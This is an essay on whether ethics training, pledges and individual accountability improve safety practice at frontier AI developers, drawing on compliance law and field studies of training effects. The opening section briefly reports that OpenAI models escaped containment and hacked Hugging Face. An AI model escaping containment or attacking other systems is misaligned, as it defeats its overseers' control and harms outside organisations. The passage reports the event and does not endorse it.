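# Ethics Training and Individual Accountability as Means of Building Safety Practice at AI Developers

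## What ethics programmes at AI developers are meant to do

An ethics programme is the set of training courses, codes of conduct, pledges and value statements a company uses to try to influence how its staff behave. Banks, engineering firms, hospitals and police forces have run such programmes for decades. In the United States they spread after 1991, when federal sentencing guidelines began to allow lower fines for convicted companies that had an effective compliance programme. Frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) now use many of the same tools. It is unclear whether these tools change how staff behave or mostly affect what a company can say and record about itself.

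In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training, and safety staff resigned in protest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Several critics blamed the companies' working culture. David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, pointed to a fast-paced culture, CNA reported. California's attorney general made a similar charge about OpenAI's "internal culture" when suing the company in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. People who accept that diagnosis might favour better training and a stronger sense of personal duty, or might instead want to change who has the power to stop a launch.

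### What safety practice consists of

Safety practice is what staff do to prevent harm from AI models. Much of it is routine technical work, which AI developers describe in published safety policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR counted twelve companies with such policies.

Before a launch, staff test the model for dangerous abilities. They might check whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, then compare the result with a threshold the company set in advance. A careless test can miss an ability, because the same model does more with better prompts and tools. METR found that seven of the twelve policies it reviewed include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities.

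Other tasks continue before and after the launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes running models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments with few outside connections. The company also encrypts model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and monitors its systems for unusual activity. When an employee, a user or an automated monitor raises the alarm, one team judges how serious the event is, and response teams look for its root cause. The company then decides whether it must report the event to the authorities. Someone also has to decide when to halt a launch or stop development. METR found conditions for halting a launch in nine policies and for halting development in eight.

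### The parts of an ethics programme

Training is the most familiar part of these programmes. OpenAI lists screening and regular training of employees and contractors among its defences against insider threats. Anthropic requires all employees to take periodic information-security training and hopes to instil a "security mindset". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that policy and gives Anthropic 50 per cent for risk culture, noting that the company covered cybersecurity training but could say more about wider efforts. Teaching staff to protect passwords is a narrower aim than teaching them to weigh a launch date against risks to the public, though a company may well call both "safety training".

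A code of conduct sets out what staff must and must not do, such as which records to keep and whom to tell about a problem. A value statement is vaguer, describing what the company cares about but not what anyone should do on a given day. For example, OpenAI writes at the start of its framework, "We build for safety at every step."

Both companies and individuals can make safety pledges. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that followed a meeting with King Charles III. A company's signature does not put any particular engineer under a promise. A personal pledge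 asks the individual engineer or researcher to sign or speak, as many doctors do with an oath.

Many companies also assign responsibility to named people. Anthropic, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff can report suspected breaches of the company's safety policy. Individual accountability means that a named person must explain decisions and can face consequences for them. Telling a thousand employees that they are all responsible is different, because no particular person can be asked to explain a decision afterwards.

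### Individual framing and structural measures

In the individual framing, usually summed up by the slogan "Safety is everyone's job", safety depends on each employee's character, choices and responsibility. On this view, harm happens because somebody failed to notice, care or speak up, and the remedy is to reach people and improve them.

A structural measure is a change to authority, incentives, staffing, procedures or technology that does not depend on each person choosing well. For example, OpenAI requires more than one person to approve access to its model weights, so a careless or bribed employee should not be able to reach them alone. Other measures redistribute authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.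 The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six US companies signed in September 2026, has a similar structure. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the signatories agree to set internal controls, form a team to oversee them, hire an outside assessor, and have an independent board committee hear from both the team and the assessor.

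Ethics training and formal safeguards overlap. When a decision needs a second approval, for example, a person who understands the risk will presumably give it with more thought. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes the practice of assigning people to question safety claims and trace plausible paths to failure. It also warns against treating safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation responds to danger, as a tool that managers can deploy. Culture affects which safety actions staff see as possible and legitimate, but a person or mechanism still has to carry them out.

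### An engineer on the eve of a launch

Suppose a frontier AI developer plans to release a model on Tuesday morning. On Monday evening, an engineer finishing the safety report notices that two version numbers differ. Another team tested whether the model would help with biological weapons, but it used a copy saved three weeks ago, and colleagues have trained the model further since then. The old result may still hold, and repeating the test would take two days. Nobody has asked the engineer to check.

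The mismatch between tested and released versions matters because a model can gain abilities late in training. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier saved copies of a model may show substantially different and often lesser capabilities than the released one. They ask developers to state which versions they tested, whether any was identical to the released model and, if none was, to estimate the difference in capability.

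In a real case like this one, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had run safety tests on "checkpoints", intermediate versions of models still in development. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The engineer's decision on Monday evening is hard partly because the engineer could take either position.

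Outsiders would have little chance of catching a mismatch between the model a company sells and the one in its safety report. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their models. Only Anthropic named the exact version that its safety evaluation covered, and even there some figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest scores across several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model on sale was the one in the report. The study covers only public disclosures, so it doesn't show how carefully companies track versions internally. But if the public record cannot reveal a mismatch, finding it depends on the people and systems inside the company.

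Each approach would change something different about that Monday evening.

| Approach | What it changes for the engineer |
|---|---|
| Training | The engineer has worked through a similar example, recognises the mismatch as a safety problem and knows whom to tell. |
| Code of conduct | A written rule obliges staff to report errors in safety records, and the engineer can point to it. |
| Personal pledge | The engineer has promised to put safety before deadlines, and may remember the promise. |
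| Value statement | The engineer can quote the company's own words to a reluctant manager. |
| "Safety is everyone's job" | The engineer treats the mismatch as a personal concern although another team ran the test. |
| Named responsibility | One person must sign that the test covers the release version and will answer for the signature. |
| Automatic check | Release software compares the version numbers and blocks the launch, whether or not the engineer notices. |
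| Independent reviewer with a veto | The engineer can take the problem to someone outside the launch team who has the power to postpone. |
| Protected reporting | The engineer can report without giving a name, and the company may not retaliate. |
| Spare time in the schedule | Two free days before the launch let the team repeat the test without moving the date. |

Some of these exist in some form at AI companies. Anthropic commits to letting staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously, protecting those who report, and sending complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, and the word "may" leaves that decision to someone's judgement.

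### The chain from training to less harm

A course cannot prevent harm directly. It has to work through the people who take it, and the usual account has five steps:

1. **Knowledge.** The engineer learns that a test on an old version does not settle the safety of the new one.
2. **Attitude.** The engineer comes to think that the gap is worth some trouble.
3. **Intention.** The engineer resolves to raise it.
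4. **Conduct.** The engineer sends the message on Monday night.
5. **Less harm.** The team repeats the test, finds a danger that the old result had hidden, and fixes it before release.

The chain can break at any step. An engineer may know the rule and still think three weeks of extra training is trivial. Another may mean to write but give up when the manager mentions the launch event. The last step is the least certain, because if the new test gives the same result as the old one, good conduct has prevented nothing. Psychologists have long used similar models. In Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, intention depends on a person's attitude, what others seem to expect, and how able the person feels to act. An engineer who knows they cannot delay a launch may never form the intention.

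A course's effect can shrink at each step of the chain from knowledge to harm. Suppose each step affects only the next and passes on half of the change that reaches it. A course that raises knowledge by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely people differ from one another, then shifts attitude by 0.5, intention by 0.25, conduct by 0.125 and harm by about 0.06. The halves are invented, and a course can also change conduct without changing attitudes, for example by giving engineers a telephone number that makes reporting easier. Still, a large gain in knowledge may lead to only a very small change in harm.

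### What each measurement captures

Researchers and companies measure different links of this chain. A completion record comes before the first link, since it shows only that somebody finished the course. A test score measures knowledge. Surveys measure attitude and intention, and they often also ask people what they have done. Those answers are part of the account, meaning what people or companies say or record about their conduct. Conduct itself is what people do at work, and measuring it requires a method other than asking them. A developer could search its logs to see how often staff compared version numbers before a release. It could also plant a mismatch in a practice launch and count how many people report it, much as security teams send their colleagues fake phishing emails.

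Incident counts are the measure closest to harm, but they are hard to interpret, partly because serious incidents are rare. If a developer averages four a year and they occur independently, chance alone will produce a year with two or fewer about one time in four. A manager who introduced a course in January could easily mistake such a year for evidence that it worked. Counts also depend on reporting, so a course that persuades staff to speak up can raise the number of recorded incidents while the real number falls.

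### How studies separate cause from coincidence

A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence that a programme caused a change. A developer with sixty teams could randomly choose thirty to take a course now and have the other thirty wait. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything but the course, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the course is probably the cause. Randomising whole teams makes more sense than randomising individuals, because engineers who take the course will pass some of it on to their teammates.

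In an observational comparison, researchers compare people who happened to take the course with people who did not, or the same people before and after it, without assigning anyone to take it. This is cheaper than an experiment and often the only option. But people who volunteer for a safety course may have been more careful to begin with, and researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as seniority.

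A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies of the same question into one average, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are usually the larger ones. It can detect an effect too small for any single study to show. However, flaws in the studies carry over into the average, which will overstate the effect if researchers left their disappointing results unpublished.

Researchers combine studies that used different scales by converting each result into an effect size. A common one, *d*, is the trained group's average minus the untrained group's, divided by the standard deviation. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the average trained person scores higher than about 58 per cent of untrained people, compared with 50 per cent if training had no effect. For an outcome with only two values, such as whether an engineer reports a planted mismatch,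 a rise from 40 to 50 per cent is also an effect of roughly 0.2.

Whether a training effect is worth having depends on how much harm a missed report would do and on which outcome was measured. The same course can have an effect of 0.8 on a quiz taken that afternoon and 0.1 on what engineers do six months later.

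## When a programme changes the record and not the conduct

An ethics programme can leave conduct unchanged and still be useful to the company that runs it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained that an organisation needs customers, courts and investors to regard it as properly run. Those outsiders expect certain offices, rules and programmes, so organisations adopt them whether or not they help with the work. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is the No Smoking sign, which protects a building's owner against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces the ban.

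Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal programme and its daily work. Meyer and Rowan thought it arose because standard procedures often fit particular jobs badly, and a manager who enforced them strictly would slow the work and document the poor fit. Managers therefore inspect lightly, avoid collecting data on results and let staff solve problems informally, while everyone assumes that the others are acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling most where results are hard to judge, and they listed research and development units among their examples. The results of AI safety work are also hard to judge, since a launch that causes no visible harm may have been safe or merely lucky.

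At the developer whose engineer found the version mismatch, decoupling might mean that every engineer has passed a course on the company rule that safety tests must cover the release version, but the launch team still routinely ships models that colleagues kept training after the tests.

Hypocrisy requires somebody who knowingly professes a standard they don't intend to keep. Decoupling can happen without such a person, because the author of the course may believe all of it and the release manager may never have thought about which copy the testers used. Ineffectiveness is a separate problem, as when the team follows the course and tests the exact release version, but the test is too crude to find the danger. Stricter enforcement of the rule would reduce decoupling but would not improve the test.

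"Ethics washing" means using ethical language to win trust or hold off regulation. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reports that critics saw many AI ethics initiatives, particularly those sponsored by industry, as virtue signalling intended to delay regulation. The charge is about motive, which does not determine conduct. Some engineers at a company guilty of ethics washing may work more carefully, and a company with no public relations motive can still have a rule that nobody follows.

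### Legal credit for having a programme

American law gives companies a financial reason to have a programme. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2023), a federal judge sentencing a company sets a base fine and adjusts it by a culpability score. Every company starts at five points, which puts the fine at one to two times the base. An effective compliance and ethics programme takes off three points, and a score of two puts the fine at 0.4 to 0.8 times the base. On a base fine of $10 million, the range drops from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

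*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reviewed thirty years of these rules for the Commission. A 2004 amendment made training, including for senior staff, a condition of the credit and required companies to promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct. *Understanding Corporate Sentencing* (Funk, 2017) explains that a company can now receive the credit even if senior people took part in the crime or condoned it, provided it meets further conditions, such as giving compliance staff direct access to the board.

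Grilli and colleagues found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021 received the credit. Nearly nine in ten had no programme. The researchers suggest that lacking an effective programme may contribute to prosecution, but their figures can't establish this because they don't include companies that stayed out of court. Seven in ten of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and firms that small probably rarely have formal programmes whether or not they break the law. Since 1999 the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider a company's programme when deciding whether to charge it, so companies with programmes may also be missing from the data because prosecutors went easier on them.

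Judges in civil cases have also given employers credit for having policies. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to mention employers' anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, to treat them as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, and to defer to employers simply for having them, without asking whether they worked. Edelman called such policies symbolic structures. Employers adopted them partly to look compliant and copied them from one another, and judges eventually took common practice for what the law required. The study covers written opinions, so it leaves out the many disputes that end in settlement, and it did not measure whether discrimination itself rose or fell.

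The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec objected to lowering penalties for companies with compliance programmes in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). A company can cheaply imitate the visible features of an effective programme, and courts and regulators struggle to spot the imitation. If they lower penalties for imitations, punishment deters less and companies spend money on structures that may do nothing. Krawiec also pointed out that the rules were vague, which gave lawyers and consultants who sell compliance services a large say in what counted as good practice.

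The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) partly answers this objection by giving prosecutors criteria for judging whether a programme is well designed, has the resources and authority to function, and works in practice. Prosecutors look out for a "paper program". They may ask whether the company has evaluated how its training affects employees' conduct, whether it has tested its hotline by tracking a report from start to finish, and whether a compliance concern has ever stopped or changed a deal. A crime does not by itself prove that the programme failed. According to the consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance, these criteria still guide assessments in 2026.

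The department also rewards disclosure, which is much harder to fake than a training record. Under the current policy, as described in the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its gains and compensate victims.

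On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for assessing programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The co-chair of its AI task force asked companies to limit AI agents' authority, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department also expects companies to have rigorous internal controls and fix problems quickly, but says it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. The measures are mostly structural, rather than checks on who has completed a course. However, prosecutors assess programmes only when they are investigating a possible crime, and releasing a poorly tested model may not be one. They would probably never hear about the engineer's problem on Monday evening.

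### Are ethics programmes ceremonial?

A ceremonial programme is one a company keeps mainly for appearance or approval. The argument that most ethics programmes are ceremonial rests on four premises, some stronger than others.

*Outsiders give companies credit for having a programme.* The judges Edelman studied did so, and prosecutors may too. Mittelstadt adds that an AI developer loses nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations, and can immediately gain trust and reputation. The size of the legal credit is uncertain. Eleven reduced scores in thirty years would be a poor return on a training budget, so if companies are buying legal protection, they must mostly be hoping for lenience before trial.

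*Outsiders cannot tell a working programme from an empty one.* Prosecutors with the power to demand documents often can, but only after the fact. Abraham and Bucknall found that the public cannot even confirm that the model on sale is the one described in the safety report.

A programme that changes conduct costs more than one that doesn't when careful conduct means delay, such as the two days needed to repeat the biological weapons test. But a script that compares version numbers costs very little, and accidents are expensive too, as OpenAI's pause in training suggests. A company that expects to pay for its own failures has reason to want a programme that works, though the reason is weaker when most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

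*Companies respond to outside pressure by choosing the least demanding programme.* Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran tested a similar claim in *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999), a survey of large US companies. They distinguished practices that are easy to keep separate from everyday decisions, such as a written code, from practices that affect those decisions, such as judging managers' ethics in performance reviews. Outside pressure was associated with the first kind, while top managers' commitment to ethics was associated with both. Company officers filled in the questionnaires at one point in time, so the study shows which things occur together in companies' accounts of themselves but cannot establish which caused which.

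If Weaver and colleagues are right, the argument's premise fails for companies whose leaders care about the result. The argument still gives good reason to expect empty programmes where outsiders apply the pressure and top management is indifferent, but it doesn't show that any particular company's programme is empty.

### What a decoupled programme does to the people inside it

Tammy MacLean and Michael Behnam argued in *The Dangers of Decoupling* (2010) that an empty programme can help misconduct become normal. They studied a large financial services firm where deceptive selling had become routine despite a formal compliance programme. Staff could see that the programme had little connection with how the firm did business, so they stopped regarding it as legitimate. Outsiders saw only the programme and took it as a sign that the firm was under control. The misconduct could then spread until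 it came to light and the firm lost its reputation.

The same could happen at the AI developer. An engineer who sees three launches go ahead on outdated tests learns that the testing rule is for show, and tells new colleagues so. The board reads that 100 per cent of staff have completed the course and sees no reason to look further, as it might have done if there had been no programme. One firm's history shows that this sequence can occur, but not how often decoupling leads to it, and researchers who start from a scandal will miss the companies where an empty programme did no damage.

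A programme adopted for show can still affect conduct, because the people who carry it out can end up bound by it. Meyer and Rowan themselves argued that staff who take part in displays of confidence also commit themselves to making things work "backstage", though they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do better or worse overall. Grilli and colleagues quote the view that the sentencing guidelines helped to create the occupation of ethics and compliance officer, and someone whose career depends on a programme has a motive to make it effective.

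The strength of this reply depends on what people do informally. Meyer and Rowan described informal coordination that keeps work running smoothly and avoids public embarrassment. In the launch example, a colleague could quietly repeat the test over a weekend, or could equally quietly correct the version number in the report. Commitment to the organisation produces both kinds of behaviour, but only repeating the test improves safety.

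### Principles without a profession

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and many had adopted a set close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Few people would dismiss all of doctors' ethical codes as ceremony, and Mittelstadt asked why similar principles should be expected to have less effect in AI development. Mittelstadt found four things in medicine that AI development lacked.

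Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas a developer's employees owe their main duty to shareholders. Over medicine's long history as a profession, scandals have forced changes to its standards. Hospitals have tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and detailed local policies. A doctor who breaks the rules can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise, while the professional bodies in computing can do little more than expel a member, who may carry on working.

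Codes of ethics seem to do little alone. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced it and built it into their culture. Mittelstadt also thought that codes for individual developers draw attention to unethical people and away from unethical organisations and business models, and proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

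The comparison is a little generous to medicine, where, as Mittelstadt acknowledges, long-standing codes did not prevent serious abuses. It also needs updating, because frontier AI developers now have safety policies with thresholds for dangerous abilities, which are far more specific than a promise to avoid harm. Outside checks are coming as well. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that signatories of the White House accord have set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the internal teams and outside auditors they promised, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. Their independent board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date.

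Three months after the companies signed it as a voluntary statement, the accord has deadlines and will bring in outside auditors, which somewhat supports the idea that ceremonial commitments can become binding. Nobody can yet tell whether the auditors will find anything or whether the companies will act on what they find. Mittelstadt's other points largely stand. The accord commits companies, but individual engineers still have no licence to lose. It also doesn't require engineers to put anyone's interests first, as doctors must with their patients.

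### Reports and breaches

A company that wants to know whether its programme still affects how staff work will often look first at internal reports of breaches, but the number of reports depends on how willing staff are to report as well as on how many breaches happen.

At a hypothetical developer, staff commit 100 breaches of the safety-testing rules in one year and report 10 per cent of them. The company then runs a course. The table shows two possible outcomes for the following year.

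| | Breaches | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| After, if staff are more careful and speak up more | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| After, if staff are less careful and keep quiet | 120 | 5% | 6 |

In the better year, reports rise by 60 per cent while breaches fall by 20 per cent. A manager who reads only the reports will think the course backfired. In the worse year, reports fall by 40 per cent while breaches rise by 20 per cent, and that manager will probably congratulate the team. Staff might have reported less because the course dwelt on punishment, or because somebody who reported a breach then missed a promotion.

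In the better year, breaches fall by 20 per cent and the share reported doubles, so reports rise by 60 per cent (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). A 60 per cent rise in reports therefore means fewer breaches only if the share reported rose by more than 60 per cent, which can't be determined from the report count alone.

The company could estimate the share of breaches that staff report by planting errors. If it plants 50 mismatched version numbers in practice launches and staff report 10 of them, the share is about 20 per cent, and 16 real reports suggest 80 real breaches. But with a sample of only 50, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent. That would mean between about 50 and 140 real breaches, so the company could not tell whether breaches had fallen from 100. This method also assumes that staff treat a planted error like a real one, which becomes doubtful once they learn about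 the planting.

A better way to count version mismatches is to use release software, which can record which version the testers used and which version the company shipped. This count doesn't depend on anybody speaking up. Many other breaches leave no such record, such as when a tester has doubts about a result and keeps them private.

### Signs of changed conduct

Completion rates, survey answers and public statements would look much the same whether a programme had changed people's conduct or only how that conduct was described, but other observations should differ.

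| What to look at | If conduct has changed | If only the account has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Release records | Fewer models ship with tests on an older version | Mismatches continue while course completion reaches 100% |
| Planted errors | More staff stop and report them | Staff report them as rarely as before |
| Launch dates | Some launches move because somebody raised a problem | No safety concern ever moves a date |
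| Confirmed reports | Reports rise, and investigators confirm about as many of them as before | Reports rise because staff file trivial ones to meet a target |
| Weeks before a deadline | Staff run the same checks as in quiet weeks | Checks shrink or move to after the launch |

Launch dates are perhaps the most telling evidence, because delaying a launch for safety means giving up something managers care about. Prosecutors use the same idea when they ask whether compliance concerns ever stopped a deal. A year without delays is ambiguous, since there may have been no problems to find, so the company would have to compare the number of delays with the number of problems revealed by its records or planted errors.

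If the developer introduced a course and an automatic version check in the same month, mismatches would fall even if nobody had learned anything from the course. Introducing the two at different times across teams would show which one reduced the mismatches. A team that has the course but not yet the check gives the clearest evidence of what training adds, because its engineers still have to notice a mismatch and decide to raise it.

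## Does ethics training change what people do?

In the best field studies, the effect of ethics training ranges from a quarter less misconduct to no detectable change. Good studies are scarce because they need records of both who took a course and what those people did afterwards, and few organisations keep both. The most useful evidence comes from US investment advisers, the employees of one multinational company and traffic police in Ghana.

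### Training and recorded misconduct

Many US investment advisers qualify by passing an exam called the Series 66. On 1 January 2010, the share of the exam covering rules and ethics fell from 80 to 50 per cent, according to MIT Sloan, and technical questions on subjects such as rates of return made up the other half. Candidates could influence which version they sat only by taking the exam earlier or later, so the change worked somewhat like an experiment.

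Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who had passed different versions of an exam but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more ethics content were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. *Yes, ethics can be taught* (Beasley, 2019) reports that the researchers had data on nearly 1.2 million securities professionals.

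Measuring whether ethics training reduces recorded misconduct takes a very large sample because recorded misconduct is rare. Suppose four advisers in every thousand commit misconduct in a year, and better training would cut that to three. Researchers would need about 55,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An AI developer with 2,000 engineers could run an equally good course and see no change in its disciplinary records.

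The advisers also studied far more than most employees do in company training. Beasley mentions a guide that recommends 75 to 100 hours of preparation. If candidates divided their time in proportion to the questions, they would have spent 60 to 80 hours on rules and ethics for the older exam and about 38 to 50 for the newer one. So the finding concerns roughly 23 to 30 extra hours of study for a test that candidates could fail. Surveys of ethics officers suggest that company training is often one session a year of less than an hour.

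The extra study seems to have done more than teach particular rules. Advisers who passed the older exam were also less likely to commit theft and forgery, which the exam did not directly address. But the effect appeared only among people who took the exam early in their careers. The Mendoza School of Business reports that advisers with years in the industry or a record of misconduct responded least.

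Advisers who qualified before 2010 may have differed from later ones in other ways. Some entered the industry during the financial crisis, which might have made them more cautious. Comparing colleagues with similar experience reduces this problem but can't remove it. The exam change also replaced some ethics questions with technical ones, so the study compares two mixes of material, and both groups studied some ethics.

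In *Does Compliance Training Decrease Corporate Misconduct?*, a Harvard dissertation, Park (2020) found that ordinary company training had a much shorter effect. Park matched one large multinational's training records with allegations of misconduct. In-person training affected employees' behaviour for about two months. Park found no evidence that video training had any effect, and suggested that training works when employees pay attention. Training had less effect where employees had more to gain from misbehaving, either because of heavy pressure to perform or because of weak public enforcement.

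The number of allegations depends partly on how willing staff are to speak up, so the effect could have lasted longer than it appeared to if people kept behaving better but gradually reported more. Still, the simplest explanation is that a course reminds people of rules they already know, and the reminder wears off.

The effect lasted for years among the advisers but two months among the multinational's staff. This may be because the advisers spent weeks preparing for an exam that decided whether they could enter the occupation, while the staff presumably already had jobs and habits. If a yearly course at an AI developer works for only two months, a course in January might influence a launch in February but would probably have little effect on an engineer who finds a version mismatch in October.

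### Honest in private

*Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with traffic police in Ghana, where many officers take bribes from drivers. The researchers randomly chose 21 of 32 police districts around Accra for a two-day course, with a week between the days. Officers discussed why they had joined the police, practised dealing with drivers through role-play, and worked on a shared identity as "Agents of Change". Afterwards they joined WhatsApp groups, and about eight months later the police gave them certificates and lapel pins at a ceremony. About half the officers in the chosen districts attended the course, and attendance depended mainly on who was on duty.

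Police officers are unlikely to answer honestly if asked whether they are corrupt, so the researchers used games in which they could earn money by lying. Before the course, each officer thought of a number from one to six, rolled a die in private and said whether the two matched. Claiming a match earned 40 cedis, about three hours' wages. If all the officers had been honest, about one in six would have claimed a match, but about 60 per cent did. Assuming that everyone with a real match claimed it, about half of those without one lied.

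Twenty months after the course, the researchers phoned 412 of the officers and asked them to toss a coin four times, paying 10 cedis for each tail they reported. If everyone were honest, about 31 per cent would report three or four tails. In districts without the course, nearly twice that share of officers did. Trained officers were about 17 percentage points less likely to do so than officers in those districts.

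This comparison is reliable only if the duty roster decided who attended more or less at random, but trained officers were slightly younger and more junior than untrained ones. The safer comparison includes everyone in the chosen districts, trained or not, because the researchers randomised whole districts. That comparison showed a reduction of about 11 percentage points, which was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for officers' characteristics. A change in a private game after 20 months is impressive, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

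Conduct on the roads improved for a much shorter time. The researchers had planned to observe police stops from minibuses, but the pandemic prevented this, so they used official records of traffic cases. They could use only 17 of the 32 districts, because the police had combined the figures for others. An officer who takes a bribe usually doesn't file a case, so a rise in cases could mean less bribery, but it could also mean that officers were working harder.

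In the three months after the course, officers in the chosen districts each filed an extra 0.26 cases per month. Before the course, officers in the comparison districts had filed about 0.19, so activity more than doubled from a very low level. Monthly fines rose by 126 cedis per officer, compared with an earlier average of 65, and stayed higher for up to six months. But over the whole period after the course, the effects on cases and fines were not significant.

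Harris and colleagues offer several explanations for why officers' honesty lasted in a game but their work improved only briefly. Officers may have needed reminders, since the WhatsApp groups were most active in the first months and cases rose again shortly after the award ceremony. Senior officers may also have discouraged the new behaviour. Junior officers in the chosen districts were about 12 percentage points less likely to be promoted than junior officers elsewhere, all of whom were promoted. Or drivers may have begun to obey the law everywhere, leaving fewer cases to file, though the researchers think this less likely because enforcement remained rare.

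The promotion figures are hard to interpret, since they cover a minority of the officers and nobody recorded why individual officers were not promoted. But they fit Park's finding that incentives weaken training. Reporting a coin toss truthfully costs only the officer a few cedis, while refusing bribes on a shared patrol may also cost colleagues money and annoy a superior.

The engineer's decision on Monday evening is more like the patrol than the coin toss, because raising the mismatch means questioning another team's work and perhaps delaying colleagues' launch. Harris and colleagues found no robust effect on answers to the survey questions closest to this decision, which asked whether officers knew how to report misconduct, had reported any, and discussed it with colleagues. They also found no robust effect on how often senior officers monitored and disciplined juniors.

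Police training may have a better record when it targets a specific task. Harris and colleagues cite a Chicago evaluation in which training officers to make decisions in difficult situations reduced the use of force and discretionary arrests. They also cite trials in several countries in which teaching officers to treat citizens fairly improved their encounters with the public. These courses taught officers to change specific behaviors, which may be easier than resisting corruption in general.

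### What staff report after training

Many studies rely on employees' own accounts. In *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?*, Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2014) surveyed bank employees before and after the bank introduced formal ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees reported seeing less unethical behaviour, expressed stronger intentions to behave ethically, and thought the bank handled ethical problems better. They also attached more importance to the bank's official values at first, but this increase had faded by the end of the study.

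Two years is much longer than Park's two months, but the bank study had no comparison group. New managers, a change in the market or a scandal at a competitor could have influenced the later answers. Employees who had taken the course may also have learned which answers sounded right. The results are a reason to doubt that such training is always ceremonial, but they are much weaker evidence about conduct than the coin tosses in Ghana.

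In *Toward Effective Codes* (2011), the business ethics scholar Muel Kaptein surveyed US employees and found more unethical behaviour at companies that communicated more often about their codes, but less where the communication was of higher quality. Perhaps constant reminders annoy people or make the rules seem empty.

Breaches could easily be the cause of frequent reminders rather than the result. Suppose an AI developer ships three models with outdated test results, and managers respond by sending a monthly reminder of the testing rules. A survey at the end of that year would find both frequent reminders and many breaches, although the breaches came first. Reminders may also teach people to recognise breaches they would have overlooked, so they report seeing more. Researchers cannot separate these explanations with a survey at one point in time. Knowing the dates of the breaches and the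 reminders would help, and varying the frequency of reminders at random would be better still.

The subject of a course seems to matter as well as its frequency. In a survey experiment, 1,005 managers at a multinational European company read about situations such as a boss demanding a kickback and said how they would respond. Managers who had attended training on a specific subject, such as corruption, were slightly more willing to report misconduct, by 0.58 points on a scale from 2 to 12 (about a quarter of a standard deviation). General compliance training made almost no difference.

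The experiment randomly assigned which code of conduct managers read, but not which training they had attended. Managers who take specialised courses may have jobs in which reporting is more familiar. Training's apparent benefit for managers' own intentions to misbehave disappeared after adjusting for factors such as rank and region. These findings give developers modest reason to prefer a course on checking test versions before release to a course on integrity.

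### What the meta-analyses measure

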